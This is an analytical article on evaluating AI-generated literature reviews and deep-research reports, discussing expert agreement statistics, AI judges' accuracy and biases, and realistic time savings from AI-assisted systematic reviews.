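Some agreement is luck, too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Two people guessing between two options would agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

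- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.43

The paper's practical upper bound of 71.4% for a model that learns to predict these votes is too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and on the rest two outvoted one. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual expert about 86% of the time (57.8% plus two-thirds of 42.2%).

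### Ranking systems and judging single reports

Experts who often disagree about individual reports can still rank systems reliably as a group. If each expert prefers the better system's report 60% of the time, the majority of 100 independent votes would favour the better system about 97% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues found that the AI judge's scores matched the annotators' preferences more closely for whole systems than for individual reports. The correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports. Kendall's tau is based on how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. Ignoring ties, 0.40 means the same order for 70% of pairs, and 0.25 means about 62%.

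The correlation of 0.40 is fragile because it covers only six systems. The annotators ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, fifth, while the benchmark ranked it second. Without Elicit, the correlation rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting Elicit's reports to a common format made them worse, which would make part of the disagreement an artefact of the test.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of AI-written research ideas, provides better evidence. Computer scientists agreed on the better idea in only 56.8% of the pairs that at least two of them had read. Yet when Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking 200 times, each time with a random half of the 105 annotators, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

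A panel of experts who agree only modestly can still show a developer which system is better overall, but one expert's verdict is much weaker evidence of whether a particular report is good. Adding votes doesn't correct for a preference that all the experts share, so if they all overrate long reports, the panel will produce a stable but wrong ranking.

### Near a topic or deep inside it

Annotators' overall preferences matched the AI judge's on 65.0% of pairs in the near-expert setting and 57.3% in the deep-expert setting, where annotators had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, whose expectations are more specific.

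The samples are too small to establish this. The two percentages come from 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, slightly more than the difference itself. The true uncertainty is larger, because the three pairs from each question are related. The settings also differed in other ways, since the mathematician joined only for the deep-expert one and another system, Falcon, replaced Elicit. Elicit had caused trouble, so replacing it should have raised agreement, which makes the drop a little more surprising. On individual measures, agreement rose from 43.3% to 54.7% for relevance but fell from 63.3% to 53.3% for citation recall.

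A follow-up gives slightly better evidence. Annotators looked again at 151 cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance, this time with the judge's reasoning where available. In both settings, they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. The statistical test gives p = 0.004, but it appears to treat 151 decisions by at most five people as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

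*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a much larger sample of 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Grant applications aren't literature reviews, and funders don't assign reviewers at random. Still, neither study supports the assumption that deeper expertise makes experts agree more.

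Deep expertise doesn't prevent mistakes either. In Huang and colleagues' study, the specialists misjudged about four in ten of the hidden claims when working alone. They had all published as first authors in the area, had proposed the research questions themselves and knew that their work contained hidden tests.

### Agreement on the whole but not on the parts

In LitReview Arena, where researchers compared AI and human literature reviews, agreement varied greatly with the quality they were judging. Zhao and colleagues give these figures for pairs of experts:

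| Quality | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Overall utility | 0.861 |
| Literature coverage | 0.833 |
| Structure | 0.639 |
| Claim support | 0.556 |
| Research suggestions | 0.556 |

Zhao and colleagues don't report how many pairs these figures are based on or how they counted ties. All five figures are multiples of 1/36, so the sample may have been as small as 36 pairs, or 18 if ties received half credit. Even with 36 pairs, the difference between overall utility and claim support is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

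The paper also states that experts agreed with each other on structure and research suggestions more than two AI judges did. Its table shows the opposite, with agreement of 0.639 for experts and 0.747 for the AI judges on structure, and 0.556 and 0.739 on research suggestions. The high consensus that Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence of a clear quality signal is for overall utility and doesn't extend to structure or research suggestions.

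Experts may agree less on claim support because they check different claims. A review can have hundreds of citations, and one reader may check three good ones while another checks three bad ones. Hwang and colleagues had this problem when annotators chose which claims to check. In the two expert settings, annotators agreed with the AI judge between 50% and 63% of the time on the citation measures. When 15 other researchers checked the same claims as the judge, agreement was 69% on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% on whether a particular citation did. The shared claims may not explain the whole difference, since the readers also changed, but giving everyone the same claims is an easy improvement.

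GPT-5.2's near-tie with human drafts on claim support could be partly noise, because agreement was low and random voting pulls every win rate towards 50%. Agreement was just as low on research suggestions, yet GPT-5.2 was far behind there. Noise is unlikely to have produced so large a gap and may have made it look smaller.

### Noise, taste and real dispute

Experts can disagree because one of them was tired and chose carelessly, because they value different things, or because their field hasn't settled the question. Asking the same person twice is one way to separate carelessness from stable differences.

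*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently experts judge answers to questions about the scientific literature. Over 400 examples, a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. When the original experts judged the same examples again at least two weeks later, they gave the same judgement 94% of the time. If experts differed only through random inconsistency, two of them should also agree about 94% of the time. So roughly 6 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement look like noise, and the other 12 look like stable differences between people. Some experts may have remembered their first judgements, in which case the share due to noise is larger.

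Some of those stable differences are matters of taste. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one annotator's rankings most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and recall, while another, given the same instructions, put much more weight on citation recall. Neither is wrong, but they wanted different reports, and a single "overall quality" score would hide that.

Other votes are mistakes. In *SciArena*, three of the paper's authors reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% defensible but open to argument, and 9% wrong. Only one author reviewed each vote, so these percentages also depend on individual judgment.

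A real dispute about the field is harder to recognise from a vote. In one LitReview Arena comparison, on the brain's dopamine reward system, the expert preferred Grok 4's draft to Claude Opus 4.5's for coverage. The expert wrote that researchers have no unified account of the dopamine circuit and that Claude's draft didn't explain this. Another expert who thinks one account is close to settled might have voted the other way. A third vote would then break the tie without settling the scientific question, and a good synthesis should describe the disagreement.

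### Choosing a panel

Who writes the questions should depend on who will use the synthesis. If it is for specialists, specialists should write them, because they know what a complete answer needs. Hwang and colleagues suggest near-experts when the aim is to test whether an AI judge can stand in for a general reader. On a panel for AI research, one specialist and one researcher from a neighbouring area could read each report. Their scores should stay separate, since the specialist may reject a report for missing a recent result that the other reader didn't need.

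The number of readers each report needs depends on whether the aim is to rank systems or to judge individual reports. For rankings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of many texts gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead recommend more raters per item, but they studied highly subjective judgments, such as whether an online comment is toxic, and wanted to capture the range of opinion. The same people rated whole batches of comments, so their ratings were related. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

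A reliable score for one report takes more readers than most studies use. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts and not from the readers. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it grows with the size of the panel:

- Reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of readers and r is the reliability of one reader

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Three such reviewers have a combined reliability of 0.51, and it takes nine to pass 0.75, a common threshold for "good". At Hwang and colleagues' pace, nine readers would spend about seven hours in total on a single question. A sensible compromise is to assign one reader, drawn from a large pool, to most questions and several readers to a random subset, so that evaluators can still measure agreement.

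Every vote should come with a written reason, preferably one that names a missing paper or a doubtful claim, so that someone else can check it. In *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of how well AI-written reports argue, an expert adjudicator re-examined both reports together with three annotators' rationales, and so could check their reasons instead of only adding a fourth vote.

Readers should vote before they discuss anything. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, describe earlier studies in which discussion brought reviewers within a group closer together, but separate groups discussing the same submission agreed no more than before, and often less. Their own trial, on 1,544 papers at a machine learning conference, found no evidence that reviewers simply follow whoever speaks first, so something else must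 explain the earlier results. Discussion may not change many decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Discussion is still worthwhile when one reader has found an error that the others missed, as long as the evaluators publish the scores from before and after.

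Whoever runs the test should also publish the spread of the experts' scores. *DRBench Pro* had three experts rate each report from 1 to 10 and used the average as its human reference. Ratings of 3, 6 and 9 have the same average as 6, 6 and 6, but a report rated 3, 6 and 9 may be excellent for one reader and useless for another. A published agreement figure should come with the tie rule, the number of pairs and some indication of how different the systems were.

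Evaluators can also decide in advance how much agreement they need. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, set minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, at 0.80 and 0.667 for two kinds of judgment. Its experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. An AI judge agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.59 against 0.48). The paper attributes this partly to the experts' disagreement and doesn't claim that the judge was better.

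## Replacing expert readers with AI judges

Expert reading is slow and expensive, and AI systems change faster than a panel can read. An AI judge can grade about as many reports for tens of dollars as Hwang and colleagues' annotators read for roughly $10,000. It can also apply the same instructions to new systems, so evaluators can add them to an old ranking without calling the experts back.

Evaluators mainly use AI judges to score a report against a rubric or to pick the better of two reports. Rubric scores show where a report fell short, but a good point that isn't on the rubric may get no credit. Pairwise comparison needs no rubric, but the result depends on the judge's own preferences. It can also depend on which report comes first, so evaluators should run each comparison in both orders.

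### A fixed rubric with expert guidance

*DEER* has 50 tasks, which began as questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Experts rewrote each question as a request for a report and removed anything that gave away the answer. Every task uses the same rubric. To write it, a panel condensed 80 reporting standards from 20 fields into seven broad qualities, then divided those into 101 items. Some items cover whether a required part is present, and others cover how well the writer handled it. For five of the seven qualities, GPT-5.2 scores each item from 1 to 10 and gives a short reason.

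An expert writes guidance for each task, because a rubric that fits every task can't specify what a report on a particular subject should contain. The guidance lists statements that the judge can check directly against the report. A second expert reviews the guidance.

The other two qualities concern evidence, and a separate program that uses GPT-5-mini measures them. It splits the report into claims and checks the cited ones against their sources. For an uncited claim, it looks for earlier sentences that the claim depends on and uses their citations. For example, if a report cites a leaderboard for a model's score and later calls the model the best of its generation without a citation, the program would check the later claim against the leaderboard.

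The program checks only certain types of claims, and its weak point is sorting claims by type. It found about 92% of the claims in a human-labelled sample, but its F1 score for sorting them, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, was only 0.69 out of 1. It therefore probably skips some claims that need checking.

The best system, GPT-5 with web search, averaged 6.67 out of 10, slightly ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research at 6.49. Most systems scored 7 or more for format and style but 4 to 5.6 for fulfilling the request. For Claude Opus 4.5, adding search raised the score for sound evidence from 2.27 to 7.03 but lowered the score for structure from 6.68 to 5.99. *DEER* suggests that outside material may blur an argument, though GPT-5's structure score hardly changed when search was added. All these models date from 2025.

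To test the method, the developers compared five AI judges with experts on 45 reports, each rated by two experts. The last column shows Krippendorff's alpha for the five judges.

| What the AI judges received | Correlation with experts | Same order as experts on pairs | Agreement among the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
| A list of broad qualities | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
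| The detailed items | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
| The detailed items and expert guidance | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% | not applicable |

The detailed items didn't improve on the broad qualities, though with 45 reports the small drops could be chance. Adding the guidance improved every measure. The AI judge therefore saved the experts' reading time, but someone with their knowledge still had to write down what a good report on each subject would contain. Evaluators can reuse that guidance for every new system until developments in the subject make it out of date.

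### Criteria from expert articles

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, put the expert knowledge into the rubric itself. They collected 132 articles and reports by experts in 22 subject areas and turned each into a research task. The tasks have 9,430 pass-or-fail criteria between them, about 71 each. Li and colleagues built the criteria in four stages:

1. A language model reads the article and proposes a task and its criteria.
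2. An AI judge marks the article against those criteria. If the article passes fewer than 90% of the criteria for facts or for analysis, some are probably invented, and the model starts again.
3. Annotators remove redundant or illogical criteria and clarify vague ones.
4. Subject experts revise everything. They spent more than 400 hours on this.

Each of Li and colleagues' criteria contains the answer, so the judge only has to look for it in the report and doesn't need to know the subject. For example, one criterion requires the report to say that small cities lose workers because of a mismatch in the kinds of jobs on offer, which is the reason given in the article. If the criterion only required reasons why small cities lose workers, a plausible but wrong reason would pass.

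In the first results, from systems available in November 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research led with 45.4%. It met 89% of the criteria for presentation but only 40% of those for finding information. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) reports 51.35% for its developers' own system, 3.17 points above Claude's deep research product running Opus 5. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is 56.1%, on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark with 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria. Different organisations produced these three figures, so the 11-point rise is approximate.

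Li and colleagues report a substantial gap between AI systems and human experts. But the only human text for each task is the article that supplied the criteria, so it meets nearly all of them by design. Another expert writing on the same question would include different facts and might also miss many of the criteria. In the LongCat comparison, ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-5.6 Sol met 52% of the analysis criteria, hardly more than the 50% for OpenAI's system in 2025. One possible reason for the small gain is that some criteria reflect one author's choices rather than what every good report needs. Scoring a second expert's report on each task would show how much of the gap between AI systems and experts is real.

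The judge was fairly accurate. On ten reports with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict as the annotators on 91.75% of criteria, compared with 88.36% for GPT-5. The 91.75% may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues chose the judge and its settings using the same ten reports. *DRBench Pro* used 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts and also found Gemini 2.5 Pro the most accurate of three judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost Li and colleagues about $0.25 per task, or $33 for all 132. An error rate of 8% means about six wrong verdicts on a typical task. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two similar reports on one question.

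### A judge that preferred AI writing

AI judges can do much worse when they have to decide which of two texts is better. Zhao and colleagues gave 500 matches from LitReview Arena to Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025. This judge was uncalibrated, meaning it had seen no examples of expert votes. The experts had ranked the human drafts first, but the judge ranked them eighth out of ten, with a rating of 310 against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. Taken literally, those ratings predict that a human draft would beat GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 matches, whereas the experts' ratings predict a human win 78% of the time. 500 matches are too few to support such an extreme figure, but the judge clearly reversed the experts' order.

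Almost all the disagreement between the judge and the experts is about the human drafts. For the nine AI systems alone, the ratings Zhao and colleagues published give a correlation of 0.97 between the judge's ranking and the experts'. This judge would have given a developer nearly the right order for the AI systems, but the wrong answer about whether AI had caught up with human experts.

The judge ranks the AI systems in the same order as the experts, except that it puts Qwen Deep Research above Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B above OpenAI Deep Research. Both swaps favour a Qwen model, and one favours the judge itself. The experts rated the systems in each pair within 40 points of each other, so the swaps could be chance, but they are a good reason not to use a judge from the same family as a system in the test.

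Adding a second judge wouldn't have exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen on overall usefulness 75% of the time, while Qwen agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Zhao and colleagues think that AI judges all favour fluent, polished text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for legal texts. Its three AI judges agreed with each other far more than its three human annotators did, but the judges' scores correlated with the humans' average scores at only 0.16 to 0.33. Disagreement among the annotators weakens this evidence. They barely agreed on how comprehensive a text was (an alpha of 0.09), so even a perfect judge would have reached a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average on that quality.

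Newer judges do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. Its scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43. Astra matched the experts as closely as they matched each other on every quality except soundness. But AI systems produced all 72 ideas, so the study can't show whether Astra would also underrate human work.

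### High ratings for surveys that lack the answers

An AI judge can be too generous even when it reads one text at a time. In *SurveyBench*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate surveys on 20 computer science topics. When the judge saw each survey alone, surveys by the four AI systems averaged between 4.97 and 5.00 out of 5 for content, and human surveys averaged 4.94. These scores are too close to the maximum to separate good surveys from bad ones.

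Sun and colleagues then showed the judge a human survey alongside each AI one and fixed the human survey's score at 5. The AI systems' average scores fell to between 4.03 and 4.42, and OpenAI's Deep Research moved from last to first among the four systems. This method can't test whether the human surveys are better, because it assumes that they are.

OpenAI's surveys had the top average, 4.42, but scored 1.97 out of 10 on topic-specific questions. A language model wrote those questions and their reference answers from paragraphs in human-written surveys, and an AI judge gave zero to any reply without enough evidence from the AI survey. AI did the scoring in both tests, so the difference comes from the judge's task.

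The low score of 1.97 also reflects how the test works. It mostly means that the OpenAI surveys contained little of the detail in particular human surveys. One question was how the organisation of tiles and pixels in image rendering relates to CUDA, a system for programming graphics chips. Sun and colleagues treat a missing answer as poor reasoning across fields, but a good survey could cover rendering without making that connection. On general questions, such as the history of the topic, the OpenAI surveys won between 47% and 78% of comparisons.

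### Planted errors

Evaluators can also test a judge without relying on anyone's preferences, by damaging a text on purpose and checking whether its score falls. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 472 pairs of original and damaged texts from the work of deep research agents. For each pair, a language model made one small change to a report or to the record of an agent's run, such as swapping two citations, removing evidence or repeating a failed search. Two annotators checked that the damaged version had the intended fault and that the original didn't.

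The judge scored the two versions separately and passed only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest pass rate for faults in reasoning, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest for faults in using tools, at 54.5%, and for faults in reports, at 47.5%.

A tie counts as a failure, and judges that score whole texts on short scales often give ties, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which is only plausible if it scored the two texts in almost every pair equally.

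Some faults were also too small to deserve a lower mark. One edit changed "admits" to "admit". Another changed a selenium compound from selenate to selenite, which makes a factual claim wrong but is hard to notice without the source or some knowledge of chemistry. The results show that scores for whole texts are insensitive to single errors, including some serious ones, but not how often a judge prefers a bad report to a good one.

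Judges caught more faults when they scored one passage or step at a time. On damaged reports, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.5% to 56.9% and that of GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3%. Without a rubric, Gemini's rate on single passages was only 23.2%. Scoring whole texts worked better for faults that build up gradually, such as drifting off the subject, so an evaluator needs both methods to catch both kinds of fault.

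The passage-by-passage test also makes the judge's task somewhat easier by showing it the piece that contains the fault. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know where the fault is and has to score every piece. *Time to REFLECT* doesn't count how often a judge would mark down a sound passage, so its results can't show how many false alarms this would produce.

### Calibrating a judge on expert votes

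Zhao and colleagues' answer to the failure in LitReview Arena is LitJudge, which shows the judge how experts voted on similar matches before it votes itself. The underlying model stays the same and only its instructions change. For each new pair of drafts, LitJudge works as follows:

1. It reduces the drafts to their headings and the first sentences of paragraphs, and maps how the paragraphs relate to each other. It then finds up to three earlier matches with the most similar maps. These serve as examples for judging structure.
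2. It finds up to three earlier matches on the closest topics, as examples for judging coverage and claim support.
3. It picks three "gap anchors", which are statements of missing research from human drafts. It looks for anchors that are relevant to the topic but different from each other.
4. It gives the model the earlier drafts with the experts' votes, the anchors and the two new drafts. The model then votes on all five qualities.

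The table shows the correlation between each judge's ranking and the experts' ranking for overall usefulness.

| Model acting as judge | No examples | Random examples | LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.634 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | not tested | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | not tested | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | not tested | 0.976 |

For Qwen, random examples produced about half of the improvement, and choosing them carefully produced the rest. Using a stronger model made as much difference as calibration, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples slightly outperformed Qwen with LitJudge. But a stronger model isn't reliably better on every quality. On claim support, GPT-5.4 without examples scored 0.370, lower than Qwen's 0.442. With LitJudge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.867.

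All these figures compare rankings of ten entries. Zhao and colleagues describe them in one place as agreement with individual expert votes, but they are the same numbers as the correlations between rankings. With only ten entries, one correction can account for most of the gain. In the published ratings, moving the human drafts from eighth place to first and changing nothing else would raise the Qwen judge's correlation from 0.64 to 0.98. (The starting figure isn't 0.467, probably because Zhao and colleagues used only the expert votes on the 500 sampled matches.)

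LitJudge could therefore have improved a lot just by learning that experts usually choose the human draft. The gap anchors may teach it this, because they all come from human drafts and show the judge what human suggestions look like. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether an anchor can come from the same draft the judge is assessing. They found that the gains carried over to held-out AI subfields, but that tests new topics, not whether the judge is recognising human writing. Reporting the correlation with human drafts excluded, and the share of single votes that match the experts' votes, would help settle this.

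Calibration can also preserve the experts' habits. Zhao and colleagues warn that LitJudge may reward familiar ways of organising a review and fashionable research directions, and discourage unusual but valuable syntheses. Choosing varied anchors reduces repetition, but every anchor still comes from what experts have already written.

This is a particular problem in AI research because the field moves so fast. LitReview Arena's topics come from surveys published between 2022 and 2025, so some of the gaps described in its human drafts may have closed since. A judge that uses those drafts as anchors could prefer a draft that repeats an old gap to one that correctly reports how it was solved. The problem would be worse if developers used LitJudge to train new systems, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, because those systems would learn to list the same gaps.

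### Deciding what a judge may score alone

An evaluator can decide which qualities to leave to an AI judge by testing each one separately:

1. List the qualities that matter to the intended reader. Evidence for one doesn't carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of SurGE, a test that uses 205 human surveys, where expert rankings support the AI scores for structure and content but not those for citations.
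2. Choose experts who resemble that reader, and name the panel with every agreement figure. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers. Even among experts, Hwang and colleagues' judge seemed closer to people near a topic than to specialists in it.
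3. Collect expert votes on pairs that include human-written texts, and keep some of the votes out of any calibration.
4. Set the pass mark in advance and say which statistic it applies to. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written humanitarian reports, the plan required agreement of 0.7 without naming a statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa, which corrects for luck.
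5. Plant serious errors in some texts, and include undamaged copies to count false alarms.
6. Let the judge score a quality alone only if the experts agree well with each other, the judge agrees with them about as well, and it catches the planted errors. Check pairs of AI texts separately from pairs that include a human text.
7. Repeat the test whenever the judge model changes, and keep sending a random sample of reports to experts.

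The figures for the uncalibrated Qwen judge show why expert agreement needs its own minimum. Suppose experts must agree with each other at least 75% of the time, and the judge must come within five percentage points of their actual agreement rate.

| Quality | Judge agrees with experts | Experts agree with each other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | Fails, because the judge is too far from the experts |
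| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | Fails, because the experts don't agree enough |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | Fails, because the experts don't agree enough |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | Fails, because the experts don't agree enough |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | Fails, because the judge is too far from the experts |

Ties may count differently in the two columns, so small differences between the columns mean little. Without the minimum, this judge would pass on claim support, structure and research suggestions, even though its rankings for those qualities correlated with the experts' at only 0.43 to 0.47.

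A stronger or calibrated judge might pass the test for coverage and overall usefulness. For the other three criteria, the evaluator should first ask experts more precise questions. Experts could check the same sample of claims, look for particular comparisons in the structure, and say whether each suggested research gap is still open. If the experts then agree with each other, the evaluator can test the judge on the same questions.

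## Measuring whether a synthesis saves a researcher time

A synthesis can get high marks from experts and AI judges and still save its reader no time. Someone has to check it before relying on it, and checking can take as long as writing the review by hand. The reader may also learn less from it than from reading the papers. Ratings and citation scores can't show either problem, because they measure the text rather than its effect on the reader.

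*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), an interview study, gives some idea of where the time goes. One participant said AI made it much faster to write search queries for PubMed, a medical database, but that reading the papers was still the slowest part. Several participants checked AI output against the original papers or other tools. One had seen so many invented sources that they stopped using AI to find literature.

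### Counting all the time

The time an AI synthesis costs a researcher has three parts:

- Total time = prompting and reading + checking + correcting

In this invented example, a review takes 20 hours by hand. The AI version has 120 claims, of which 6 (5%) are wrong. Prompting and reading take 1 hour, checking takes 4 minutes per claim, and correcting takes 10 minutes per error.

| Claims checked | Prompting and reading | Checking | Correcting | Total | Gain | Errors left, on average |
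|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 20 times | 6 |
| A random quarter | 1 hour | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 3.25 hours | About 6 times | 4.5 |
| All | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 2 times | 0 |

The same review is 2, 6 or 20 times faster depending on how much the researcher checks, so a claimed speed-up means little unless the number of remaining errors is reported with it. Checking a quarter of the claims can also give the researcher false confidence in the review, because there is about a 17% chance that the 30 sampled claims include none of the six errors.

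For a researcher who checks every claim, faster checking saves much more time than better accuracy. Halving the error rate cuts the total from 10 hours to 9.5. Halving the checking time, for instance by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it, cuts the total to 6 hours. If checking takes 9 minutes per claim, the synthesis saves no time.

The example favours AI by assuming that the checker catches every error and that no important paper is missing. But it also favours the handwritten review by assuming that it is perfect. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. A fair comparison would count the errors in both versions.

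### The "weeks to hours" paper

Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (3 December 2026) reported that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, citing a paper by academics at Oxford and Imperial College London. The paper is almost certainly *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), which has authors at both universities and reports a 19.3-fold speedup. It tests AgentSLR, a system that automates much of a systematic review, against the work of experts who review research on diseases such as Ebola and Zika.

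| Stage | Articles, on average | AgentSLR, hours | People, estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading and converting articles | 9,132 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 9,132 | 1.6 | 114 |
| Screening full texts | 1,102 | 0.6 | 73 |
| Extracting data | 395 | 13.4 | 198 |
| Total | | 20 | 385 |

The AgentSLR times come from the system's logs, but the human times are estimates from one researcher who often works on these reviews. That researcher estimated that screening takes 30 to 60 seconds per abstract and 2 to 6 minutes per full text. The ends of those ranges give a gain of 15 to 23 times, so "nearly 20" is a reasonable estimate for these stages.

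However, the 20 hours include no time for a person to check or correct the output, and neither total includes writing the review. Six epidemiologists audited a sample of the extracted data and found that 17% to 23% of the completed entries were inaccurate, compared with 5% in the invented example. If an expert needs 10 minutes to check and correct the data from each article, 395 articles would take 66 hours, and the saving in human working time would fall from a factor of 19 to about 6.

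Screening has a similar problem. AgentSLR's recall was 81% when it did all the screening and 92% when people screened the abstracts first. But screening by people adds 114 hours of work, which limits the speedup to about 3.4 times even if no other step needs a person. When the system skipped the abstracts and screened every full text, recall was 89% with no human work, but it included more irrelevant articles.

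The paper recommends that humans supervise AgentSLR and doesn't claim it can replace experts. It leaves measuring uplift (how much more a researcher achieves with AI than without it) to future work. The epidemiologists said the output gave them a starting point they could correct.

The audited data came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that is now old, and newer systems do better. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used newer models and beat AgentSLR on the same experts' data, though they scored only five types of extracted information and had tuned their screening method on that data. ReviewPilot also shows the passage behind each extracted value, which could save a lot of checking time. But the system confirms only that the passage exists, so a person still has to decide whether it supports the value.

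### Three versions of one review

Unlike the "weeks to hours" paper, *Writing literature reviews with AI* (March 2026) compares the content of finished reviews but not the hours spent on them. Four researchers at the London School of Economics collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Two of them chose the 31 most relevant papers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 31, but only six were on both lists. Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list, and the researchers edited the one based on their own list.

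The review based on Claude's papers was mainstream and politically neutral. It called for future research on power and on the experience of poorer countries, but the review based on the researchers' papers showed that much of this research already existed. This is a serious error for anyone choosing a project, and a reader with only the first review would have had no reason to suspect it.

The review from the researchers' papers also had faults. It criticised the field's main theory without explaining it, and it left out 11 of the 31 papers. One researcher spent eight hours finding and adding what was missing. The team thought drafting a review from existing notes would usually take less time than that. In the invented example, another eight hours would raise the total for a fully checked review from 10 to 18 hours, which would save almost no time over writing it by hand.

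A limit of 1,500 words allows fewer than 50 words per paper, which may explain some of the omissions and vague sentences. The study covers one topic, and the researchers judged their own edits. They also didn't time a version written entirely without AI, so their conclusion that AI saves less time than people expect rests mostly on those eight hours. The study is good evidence that omissions can take a long time to fix, but it can't show how much time AI saves overall.

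### Speed, value and unreliable estimates

People's own estimates of how much time AI saves them vary a lot. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 13 climate scientists and an AI assistant from Google DeepMind assessed the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. The scientists logged about 46.5 hours between them and estimated that similar work would normally take 100 to 200 hours, a speed-up of roughly two to four times. But when asked directly about the speed-up in a survey, seven chose "2–3x" and four chose more than 10x. At a tenfold speed-up, the report would have taken 465 hours without AI, far more than the group's typical estimate.

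The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, participants had to say how much time they expected to save, and every answer they could choose was a saving. When another question allowed a negative answer, 11% said the tool was less efficient than their usual methods.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared people's estimates with timed work. In its early-2025 trial with software developers, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's May 2026 report on a survey of 349 technical workers therefore treats the results with caution. It also separates two kinds of gain:

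- **Speed:** how much longer would the same tasks have taken without AI?
- **Value:** how much more valuable is the person's work with AI?

The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected a difference because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

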